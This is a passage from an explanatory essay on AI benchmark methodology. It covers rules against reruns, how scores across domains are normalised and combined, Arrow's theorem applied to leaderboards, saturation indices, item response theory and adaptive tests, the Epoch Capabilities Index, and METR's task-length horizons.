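There are two reasons for the ban on web search. ARC Prize worries that searches could leak private test items, and Burnell and colleagues note that a history test with internet access measures search ability rather than memory. A designer who wants to test research skills can allow web search in a separate domain, for both models and people.

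The rule on attempts prevents a subtler kind of inflation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then reran every game that scored below 80 with another model, Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this, but the result reflects two models and a second attempt at low-scoring games. Rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the higher score raises the average even when the same system does both runs. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on any game, for an average of 75. If the tester reruns every game that scored 60 once and keeps the better result, the average rises to 82.5.

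Picking the best of several reasoning settings has a similar effect. The tester should name one setting in advance or publish the results for all of them, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

If engineers could change the prompt, the model or the memory settings for each domain, the total score could come from 20 narrow systems presented as one. The benchmark therefore bans such changes between domains. A system may still choose among its own components without human help, because that choice is part of what the benchmark tests.

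Systems that rewrite themselves are a harder case. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt while it plays. This is a form of learning, and a benchmark of general ability should allow it. But the tester should restore the same saved copy of the system at the start of each domain, so that the order of the domains does not affect the scores. To test whether learning in one domain helps in the next, designers can run the domains in sequence without the reset and report that result separately.

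## Combining scores from different domains

A benchmark with 20 domains gives each system 20 scores, which testers can't simply add. One may be the percentage of four-option questions answered correctly, another the share of programs that pass their tests, and another the number of points in a game. Testers have to convert the scores to one scale and then choose a rule for combining them. Both the conversion method and the rule can affect which system comes first.

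### Putting scores on one scale

The human-normalised score does the conversion with two reference points:

$$z = \frac{s - c}{h - c}$$

where $s$ is the system's score, $c$ is the chance level and $h$ is the human baseline. Suppose that people get 85% of a set of four-option questions right. A system that gets 55% then has a normalised score of (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.5, which puts it halfway between guessing and the human baseline. On open questions, where guessing earns nothing, a system that gets 51% when people get 60% has a normalised score of 0.85.

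The division also gives each domain an unintended weight, which is larger when people score closer to chance. If people get 85% on the four-option questions, each extra percentage point adds 1/60 to the normalised score. If the questions were harder and people got only 35%, each point would add 1/10, six times as much. Luck would also have a larger effect. On 50 such questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is 0.1 on the normalised scale if people get 85% and 0.6 if they get 35%.

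Atari scores need a common scale before they can be combined across games. In the reference scores in *Atari-5* (2022), the human baseline is 30.5 points in Breakout and 47,389 in Asteroids. Random play gets 1.72 points in Breakout, 28.78 below the human baseline. In Double Dunk, a basketball game scored by the difference between the two sides, random play loses by 18.55 points and the human baseline is a loss by 16.4, a gap of only 2.15 points.

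Suppose an agent has a normalised score of 0.5 on 55 of the 57 commonly used games, but gets 800 points in Breakout and wins at Double Dunk by 20. Its normalised scores in those two games are 27.7 and 17.9, which raise its mean over all 57 to 1.28. It appears to be 28% better than people, although it falls well short of them in 55 games. *The Reactor* (2017), which introduced one such agent, warned that comparing mean scores amounts to comparing agents on a handful of games.

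The median of the 57 scores is 0.5, which describes this agent much better. But the median does not reflect progress on the hardest games. *The Reactor* points out that an agent that scores nothing in the notoriously hard Montezuma's Revenge gets the same median as one that scores 2,500, because both scores are below the human level. Developers can also raise the median by tuning an agent for the games where its scores are near the middle of its range, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). The review also describes a capped score, which counts anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. Capping prevents any one game from dominating the mean, but the mean then no longer reflects progress beyond the human baseline.

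That baseline was low. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes it as a beginner's level and expresses the human world records as percentages of it. The records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, compared with 200% and 800% for Rainbow, a leading agent of the time. Researchers still use the old reference scores, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Keeping them fixed makes new results comparable with old ones, but a score above 100% shows only that an agent beat those particular players.

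A designer can also scale scores without a human baseline, using the lowest and highest possible scores in each game. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) notes that this makes games comparable but does not show how far an agent is from the average person.

### One gap in an otherwise strong system

Even when the scores share a scale, the rule for combining them matters. Suppose 0 stands for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. System A scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while system B scores 75 in all ten.

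| Rule | A | B | Score A needs in the tenth domain to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81 | 75 | Already ahead |
| Median | 90 | 75 | Already ahead |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 75 | Already ahead |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 75 | About 15 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 75 | 30 |
| Minimum | 0 | 75 | 75 |

The interquartile mean, which *Hadamard Representation* (2024) uses for a set of robot-control tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It protects against outliers like the Breakout score, but it also hides A's gap completely. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and it penalises low scores even more heavily.

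A's lead on the arithmetic mean depends on equal weights. If the tenth domain counted for more than a sixth of the total, B would be ahead.

One way to choose between the rules is to ask how many domains a real job draws on. Suppose a score of 90 means a 90% chance of coping with the part of a job that falls in that domain, and that the chances are independent. If every job draws on one domain picked at random, A completes 81% of jobs and B 75%, the same as their arithmetic means. If every job draws on all ten, A always fails and B succeeds 5.6% of the time, so the geometric mean ranks them correctly. A still completes more jobs than B when each job draws on seven random domains, but fewer when each draws on eight or more.

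This calculation favours A because it treats all domains as equally necessary. If the tenth domain is memory and nearly every long job needs memory, A will fail most long jobs, even those that involve few other domains. Which abilities a system lacks therefore matters more than how many it lacks, and none of the rules in the table reflects this unless the designer adds weights.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes calculating a whole family of averages instead of choosing one:

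$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $x_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. An even system has a flat curve, and an uneven one has a curve that drops as $p$ falls. The paper suggests the area under the curve as a single summary.

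A and B score the same when $p$ is about 0.58. Averaged over values of $p$ from −1 to 1, A scores about 32 and B about 75. Averaged from 0.5 to 1, A scores about 78 and B about 75. Averaging over $p$ therefore replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a range, which also affects the ranking.

Rules that penalise gaps also magnify small errors near zero. If A scored 1 instead of 0 in the tenth domain, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 57, and a score of 10 would bring it to 72. A few lucky guesses could produce most of that rise. A score below chance becomes negative when normalised, so the designer has to raise it to zero before taking a geometric mean.

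### An equal-weight score for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give up to 10 points for each of the ten abilities they took from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and add the points to get an "AGI score" out of 100. A score of 100 represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult. In the latest version of their paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 gets 27 and GPT-5 gets 57.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
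|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The paper describes the equal weights as one of many possible choices, made to reward breadth. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of the other 70. Its score would be 68 if those three abilities made up half of the total, and 46 if they made up a tenth. The weights within each ability also matter. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, as much as inductive reasoning and twice as much as deduction.

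A stricter rule would hide GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4. GPT-5 did better in seven of the ten abilities, but both systems score zero for storing long-term memories, so their overall score would be zero under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean or the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* makes the same objection to the minimum, which changes only when the weakest ability improves.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues nevertheless share the concern behind the stricter rules. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with no long-term storage could score 90 despite having a kind of amnesia. A sum reflects this limit poorly, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

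A system's strengths can partly make up for its weaknesses, which is a reason to add its scores together. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term storage by giving it a very long text to work from, and reduce its factual errors by letting it search. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues regard these workarounds as brittle, because when a job builds up context over days or weeks, working from a long text requires too much computation and eventually fails. If they are right, a high total score overstates a system's ability more on long jobs than on short ones.

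### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that gives a system's percentile for each of the ten faculties, without combining them into a total. They expect a system above the median in all ten to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten to match almost anyone in the sample.

If adults' scores in every domain follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, A is at about the 98th percentile in nine domains and at the bottom in the tenth. B is at the 69th percentile in all ten, so only B meets the standard of beating the median in every domain.

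Few people would meet that standard. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in 11 would score above the median in all ten. A system that falls below the median in one or two faculties may therefore still have abilities as even as a typical adult's. To check this, designers would need to test the same people in every faculty and publish each person's scores.

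A profile still requires combining scores, because each faculty has several tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest either averaging the task results or fitting a statistical model such as item response theory. They also want error margins on every percentile, because the tasks may be poor, may measure something other than the faculty, or may give different results on a second run. With ten faculties, at least one percentile is likely to be misleading.

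### Evenness across levels of difficulty

The methods so far require someone to divide the tasks into domains. Another measure of evenness avoids this by ordering items by difficulty, and it separates capability from generality, which a total score combines. Capability is how far up the difficulty scale a system gets, and generality is how reliably it solves everything easier than that.

For each level of difficulty, the tester works out the share of items that the system solves and plots the shares as a curve. Capability, $C$, is the area under the curve. The tester also needs $\bar d$, the average difficulty of the solved items when every level has equally many. The spread of the successes is then

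$$S = \sqrt{C\,(2\bar d - C)}$$

and generality is $1/S$. A system that solves every item up to some level and none beyond it has an average difficulty of exactly half its capability, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite.

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10. B solves everything up to 7.5 in all ten domains, which gives it a capability of 7.5 and a spread of 0. A solves everything up to 9 in nine domains and nothing in the tenth, so its curve stays at 0.9 up to level 9 and then drops to zero. Its capability is 8.1 and its average difficulty is 4.5. Its spread is $\sqrt{8.1 \times 0.9}$, or 2.7, and its generality is about 0.37. A is therefore more capable than B but less general. A system that solves everything only up to level 2 would be just as general as B, so neither capability nor generality is enough by itself.

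A's gap shows up here as failures on easy items, even if nobody has labelled the tenth domain. But this approach requires difficulty to mean the same thing in every domain and for every system. Recognising a friend's face is easy for nearly all adults and long division is not, while the reverse was true of computers for decades. A designer who bases difficulty ratings on human results will therefore measure how closely a system's failures follow the human pattern.

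### Tasks as voters

A designer can avoid the need for a common scale by using only each task's ranking of the models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call these benchmarks ordinal and those that average scores cardinal. A common ordinal rule is the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, averaged over tasks. This rule ignores margins, so if model A beats model B in nine domains out of ten, losing the tenth by 75 points counts the same as losing it by one.

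Their example has nine tasks and three models, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar. A fourth model, Elm, then joins.

| Tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash, Birch, Elm, Cedar |
| 3 | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch, Elm, Cedar, Ash |
| 2 | Cedar, Ash, Birch | Cedar, Ash, Birch, Elm |

Before Elm is added, Ash and Birch win ten comparisons each and Cedar wins seven. Elm loses to Birch on all nine tasks but to Ash on only six, so adding it brings Birch to 19 wins and Ash to 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17, which does not affect the order). Birch now leads, although the order of Ash, Birch and Cedar within each task has not changed.

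Pairwise majority compares two models by which one wins on more tasks, so adding a new model doesn't affect the comparison between existing ones. But it produces no ranking here, because Ash beats Birch by 6 tasks to 3, Birch beats Cedar by 7 to 2, and Cedar beats Ash by 5 to 4.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever rule can avoid all such trouble. In Zhang and Hardt's version, with at least three tasks and three models, no rule that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking can meet four conditions together:

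- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task settles the order of every pair.

The mean win rate does not meet the condition about pairs, as the Elm example shows. Pairwise majority meets that condition but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Copying the ranking from one task meets every condition except the one that forbids a single task from deciding the overall ranking.

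Averages of scores fall outside the theorem because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. Adding a newcomer to the comparison does not change Ash's mean. But averaging requires the tasks to have comparable scales, and a task with a very wide range of scores can almost determine the overall ranking by itself, as Breakout does.

### Diversity, stability and cheating

Zhang and Hardt then measured how easily irrelevant changes alter the rankings on real benchmarks. For seven cardinal benchmarks, they replaced part of each task's answer key with random answers, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but should not change their order. For eleven ordinal benchmarks, they started with the top fifth of the models and added some of the rest. In both cases they searched for the changes that altered the rankings most.

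Benchmarks with more disagreement between task results were also less stable. On the cardinal benchmarks, disagreement had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order. The search could reverse 54% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where results from the six tasks disagreed strongly, but only 12% on SuperGLUE, where task results largely agreed. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, on the ordinal benchmarks, where some missing scores had to be estimated.

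The "irrelevant" changes to the cardinal benchmarks could be substantial. The search could scramble 99% of a task's answer key, which almost removes the task from the average. When at least half of every key had to stay intact, it could reverse the order of only 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The result is best read as showing that a ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted, unless the tasks rank the models in much the same order. A broad benchmark needs tasks that differ, so its designers can't expect its ranking to hold under every reasonable set of weights.

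The rules also differ in how easily a developer can cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score there and changes nothing elsewhere. For the median model, the numbers were:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
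|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a few very large gains can make up for ordinary results elsewhere, whereas under the mean win rate a perfect score on one task earns no more than a narrow first place. However, the typical model is not the one most likely to be trained on benchmark tasks to raise its score, and strong models would need to train on far fewer tasks. Training on five MMLU subjects would be enough for three of the models (14%) under the mean and one (5%) under the mean win rate.

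HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, first combined scores using the mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 its new Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, since win rates depended on which other models were in the comparison and were sensitive to tiny differences in score.

### Metrics as voters

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility. It treats metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters, with each metric giving a separate ranking of the models within each MMLU subject, whereas Zhang and Hardt treat whole tasks as the voters.

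In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. When models were ordered by average rank, adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of at least two of them in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

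The figure of 51 overstates how common cycles are, because a subject counted if even one cycle appeared among 20 sets of three metrics and as many as 1,540 sets of three models. With accuracy, speed and length as the metrics, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 81% of the cases tested.

Cycles cannot occur if the metrics' rankings have any of three structures:

- Single-peaked: the models fit on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
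- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric places one group entirely above the other.
- Nearly unanimous: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Pairwise majority then gives a proper ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions if the number of metrics is odd or, in the nearly unanimous case, at least three. At least one structure held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics tested. Sets made up only of accuracy metrics did best, with 99% single-peaked in every subject. But those four metrics were all ways of checking whether an answer matches the key, which left little room for their rankings to differ. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of the individual cases were single-peaked. Larger sets of models also fit the structures less often.

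None of this removes the trade-off that Zhang and Hardt found, because it concerns metrics within a subject rather than tasks across a benchmark. The same conditions could apply to tasks, but they are harder to meet because designers of broad benchmarks look for tasks that rank systems differently. The evidence about first place is somewhat reassuring. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats tasks as voters and reports that both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard had a model that beat each of the others on a majority of tasks.

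Where no structure holds, *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether pairwise majority still gives a consistent ranking, and then whether one model beats all the others. If neither is true, the designer can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The buyer then chooses from that shortlist by whatever matters most for the job, such as accuracy. Of 80 datasets used to compare seven older machine-learning methods, only four had one of the structures, but 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the methods could be narrowed to a shortlist.

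## Leaving room above and below the scores

Combining scores cannot recover a difference between systems that is missing from the individual scores. If a test is too easy, a good system and a much better one both score near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. If it is too hard, both score near chance, which is called a floor effect.

Suppose three systems take a test of 100 four-option questions. One can solve none of them, one can solve two and one can solve five, and all three pick answers at random for the rest. Their expected scores are 25%, 26.5% and 28.75%. Luck typically moves each score by about four points, so a single run can easily rank them in the wrong order.

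### Where the ceiling is

Wrong answer keys put the ceiling below 100%. Suppose 6% of the keys in a 1,000-question test are wrong, close to the estimated share of faulty questions in MMLU. A solver that makes no mistakes then scores about 94%. A system that scores 93% has solved roughly 99% of the sound questions and has almost no room to improve. A system that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 30 of the 60 faulty questions, which suggests memorisation.

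The gap between 93% and 94% is also within sampling error. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{1000} + \frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 2.2 points either way. The test would need about 4,700 questions before a one-point gap reached that margin.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. A question-by-question comparison can be more precise, because only the questions on which the systems differ affect the gap. If one system solves ten questions that the other misses, and misses none that the other solves, luck alone would produce a split that uneven about 1 time in 500. For a split of 35 to 25, the chance is about 1 in 4. Outsiders can make this comparison only if testers publish the results for each question.

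Ceilings also hide differences between systems and people. The expert estimate for MMLU is 89.8%, and a perfect solver would score about 93.5% if Gema and colleagues are right about the faulty questions. A model slightly better than those experts would therefore score within four points of one that is far better.

### What counts as saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but not approaching that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ from each other.

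They collected 60 text benchmarks, recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, size and answer format, and calculated a saturation index from the scores of the top five models:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $n$ is the number of test items. $R$ compares the gap between the two scores with the expected noise, and $S$ approaches 1 as the gap disappears. In 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, and in 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

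The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where ordinary statistics would use $n$, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If the best model scores 90% on a test of that size and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82, whereas with $n$ it would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used $n$ instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although their order hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

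Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, although the simple trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index. The same scores of 90% and 88% on only 100 questions would give an index of 0.98.

The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. It therefore can't tell whether scores are clustered near the top of the scale or near the bottom. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the models scored between 0 and 0.5%. On 55 games, any scores in that range give an index of at least 0.96, even though almost the whole scale lay above them. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that tightly clustered low scores do not mean models have solved the task.

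### Expert curation and hidden test data

Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard were among those still separating the top models after long exposure. This is only tentative support for paying for expert work, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks, or between multiple-choice and open-answer ones.

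Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that memorisation is harmless. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. That range is consistent with secrecy helping a great deal or not at all.

Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether models earned their scores, because it concerns how spread out the scores are. Suppose five models each score 60% on a 1,000-question test, which gives an index of 1. One developer then trains its model on a fifth of the test items, and its score rises to 68%. The index falls to 0.64, so cheating has made the benchmark look less saturated. If all five developers did the same, the scores would be equal again and the index would return to 1, even though every score would be eight points too high.

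A private test can also saturate because models have learned to do the task, in which case its designer needs harder items. If a test has leaked, the designer can't trust the scores at all. Akhtar and colleagues treat memorisation as a well-documented risk, but their finding counts against relying on secrecy alone to extend a benchmark's life. They recommend combining larger tests with regular new items and rules for when to retire a benchmark.

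### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3 went faster, despite its expert designers and withheld games. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness.

A ceiling on scores can also hide differences between settings. Astra's score varied widely with the reasoning setting on the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where every setting scored above 96%. More reasoning may still have helped with the adapter, but the benchmark could not measure much improvement because the scores were already so close to the maximum.

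ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to distinguish machines from people even after machines began to win, because it thought machines would need to explore much more. The results were closer to all or nothing, and leading models usually played within the range of human efficiency once they had understood a game's mechanics. Scores on a benchmark of this kind pass quickly through the useful middle of the scale, because a model that can win one level can also win many others. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and systems that improve themselves.

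### Which items tell two strong systems apart

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and $a$ is its slope, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

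For two strong systems with abilities of 2 and 2.5, the last column shows how many items of each kind a test needs before the expected gap between their scores reaches the 95% margin of error.

| Item | Difficulty | Slope | Weaker system | Stronger system | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 860 |
| Well matched | 2.25 | 1 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 120 |
| Well matched and steep | 2.25 | 2 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 30 |
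| Very hard | 6 | 1 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1,380 |

Thirty well-chosen items measure a test-taker's ability as precisely as 860 easy ones. Statisticians call an item's contribution to this precision its information, $a^2P(1-P)$, which is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same model to benchmarks and plots the standard error at each level of ability.

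*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) criticises simple averages because they ignore difficulty. Ignoring difficulty matters less when every system takes the same items. If the items also have equal slopes, as in the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information the test gives about ability. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, covers this result in detail. Averages mislead more when slopes vary widely or systems take different items.

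### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test uses the information formula to choose items during the test:

1. Start with an item of medium difficulty.
2. After each answer, estimate the system's ability from all its answers so far.
3. Give it the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
4. Stop when the standard error, $1/\sqrt{\text{total information}}$, is small enough.

For the weaker system above, well-matched items with a slope of 2 contribute up to 1 unit of information each, so about 25 of them bring the standard error down to 0.2, compared with about 550 of the easy items. The saving is considerable when one game costs hundreds of dollars to run.

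Wrong answer keys are a particular danger in adaptive tests, which give the hardest-looking questions to the strongest systems. Strong systems fail a question with a wrong key, so it can look very hard. A question's slope, which measures how much success rises with ability, can help catch these errors because a wrong key may make the slope flat or negative. Designers should therefore check questions with low or negative slopes before adding them to the pool.

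Adaptive tests also make it harder to compare models with people. A person and a model will usually receive different items, so the comparison is valid only if the difficulty ratings are accurate for both.

### Putting different tests on one scale

The same model can compare systems that took different tests, if another system took both. Suppose Ada scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Her ability is then 1 unit above the difficulty of the easy test and 1 unit below that of the hard test, so the tests are 2 units apart. If Ben takes only the easy test, Cleo takes only the hard one, and both score 50%, their abilities equal the difficulties of their tests. Cleo is therefore 2 units more able than Ben.

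The link is only as accurate as the results that connect the tests. If Ada had memorised part of the easy test and would otherwise have scored 50%, the tests would really be only 1 unit apart, and the estimate of Cleo's lead would be twice the true figure. Real scales use many overlapping results so that they don't depend on one test-taker.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. The index uses the formula above with a benchmark in place of an item, and fits every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. The fit produces a range of plausible estimates for each value, and Epoch AI publishes their average with a 90% interval. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies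 only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because scores near either end provide little information.

A benchmark with a shallower slope leaves more room above and below its midpoint. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models better near 145. WeirdML is more useful for comparing two models at 165 and 170, because the formula predicts scores of 83% and 88% on it, compared with 98.4% and 99.4% on ARC-AGI.

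Epoch AI points out that the index has no maximum and that its values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. New data can shift old values slightly, and developers can still raise a model's index by training it for particular benchmarks.

A linked scale has room above or below the scores only if at least one of its benchmarks does. If the best models score 99% on every benchmark, their positions on the scale depend on a few errors. The scale also has no human reference point, because Epoch AI fits it to models' scores alone. People could take the same benchmarks, but some items are easy for people and hard for models, so a single order of difficulty may not fit both groups.

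### Caps and problems that people can only check

Once systems pass the human baseline, designers have to decide whether scores should keep rising. A cap keeps the comparison with people simple but hides any differences above it. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed only about half as many actions as the human baseline. A level completed with half the baseline's actions would score 4 without the 1.15 cap, but with the cap it scores no more than a level completed with 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Publishing the raw action counts preserves the difference without letting it dominate the total.

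Another option is to set problems that people can check but not solve. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute. Nobody can factor a number with hundreds of digits by hand, but a computer can check proposed factors instantly. Proof checkers can verify mathematical proofs in the same way.

Using open problems means giving up the human baseline, since people would score zero. The designer can report only that no person has solved a problem, which may mean that it is very hard or that few people have tried. If every system fails, the problem may be too hard for them (a floor effect) or may have no solution. Once a problem is solved, it is hard to reuse because its solution soon spreads.

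### Task length as a scale

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Paid specialists with about five years' experience attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against task length:

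$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in human time, $\beta$ is the slope and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length at which it has a 50% chance. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed at 77% of 3-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of solving every task of that length. It also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended.

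The scale has no upper limit in principle, but every set of tasks does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the new limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

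METR responded by adding tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In METR's original results, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that rate, if a task set left room for this length to quadruple, models would reach its limit in about eight months. Timing people is also slow. Three attempts at each of 40 tasks that last 40 hours would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, or about two and a half years for one person.

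Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because progress on tasks that a program can check may not carry over to other work. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement, which are harder to score. In one of the two that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. METR does rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

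Models still have room to improve on tasks drawn from real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But people have to grade such work, and their judgements are harder to repeat than a program's.

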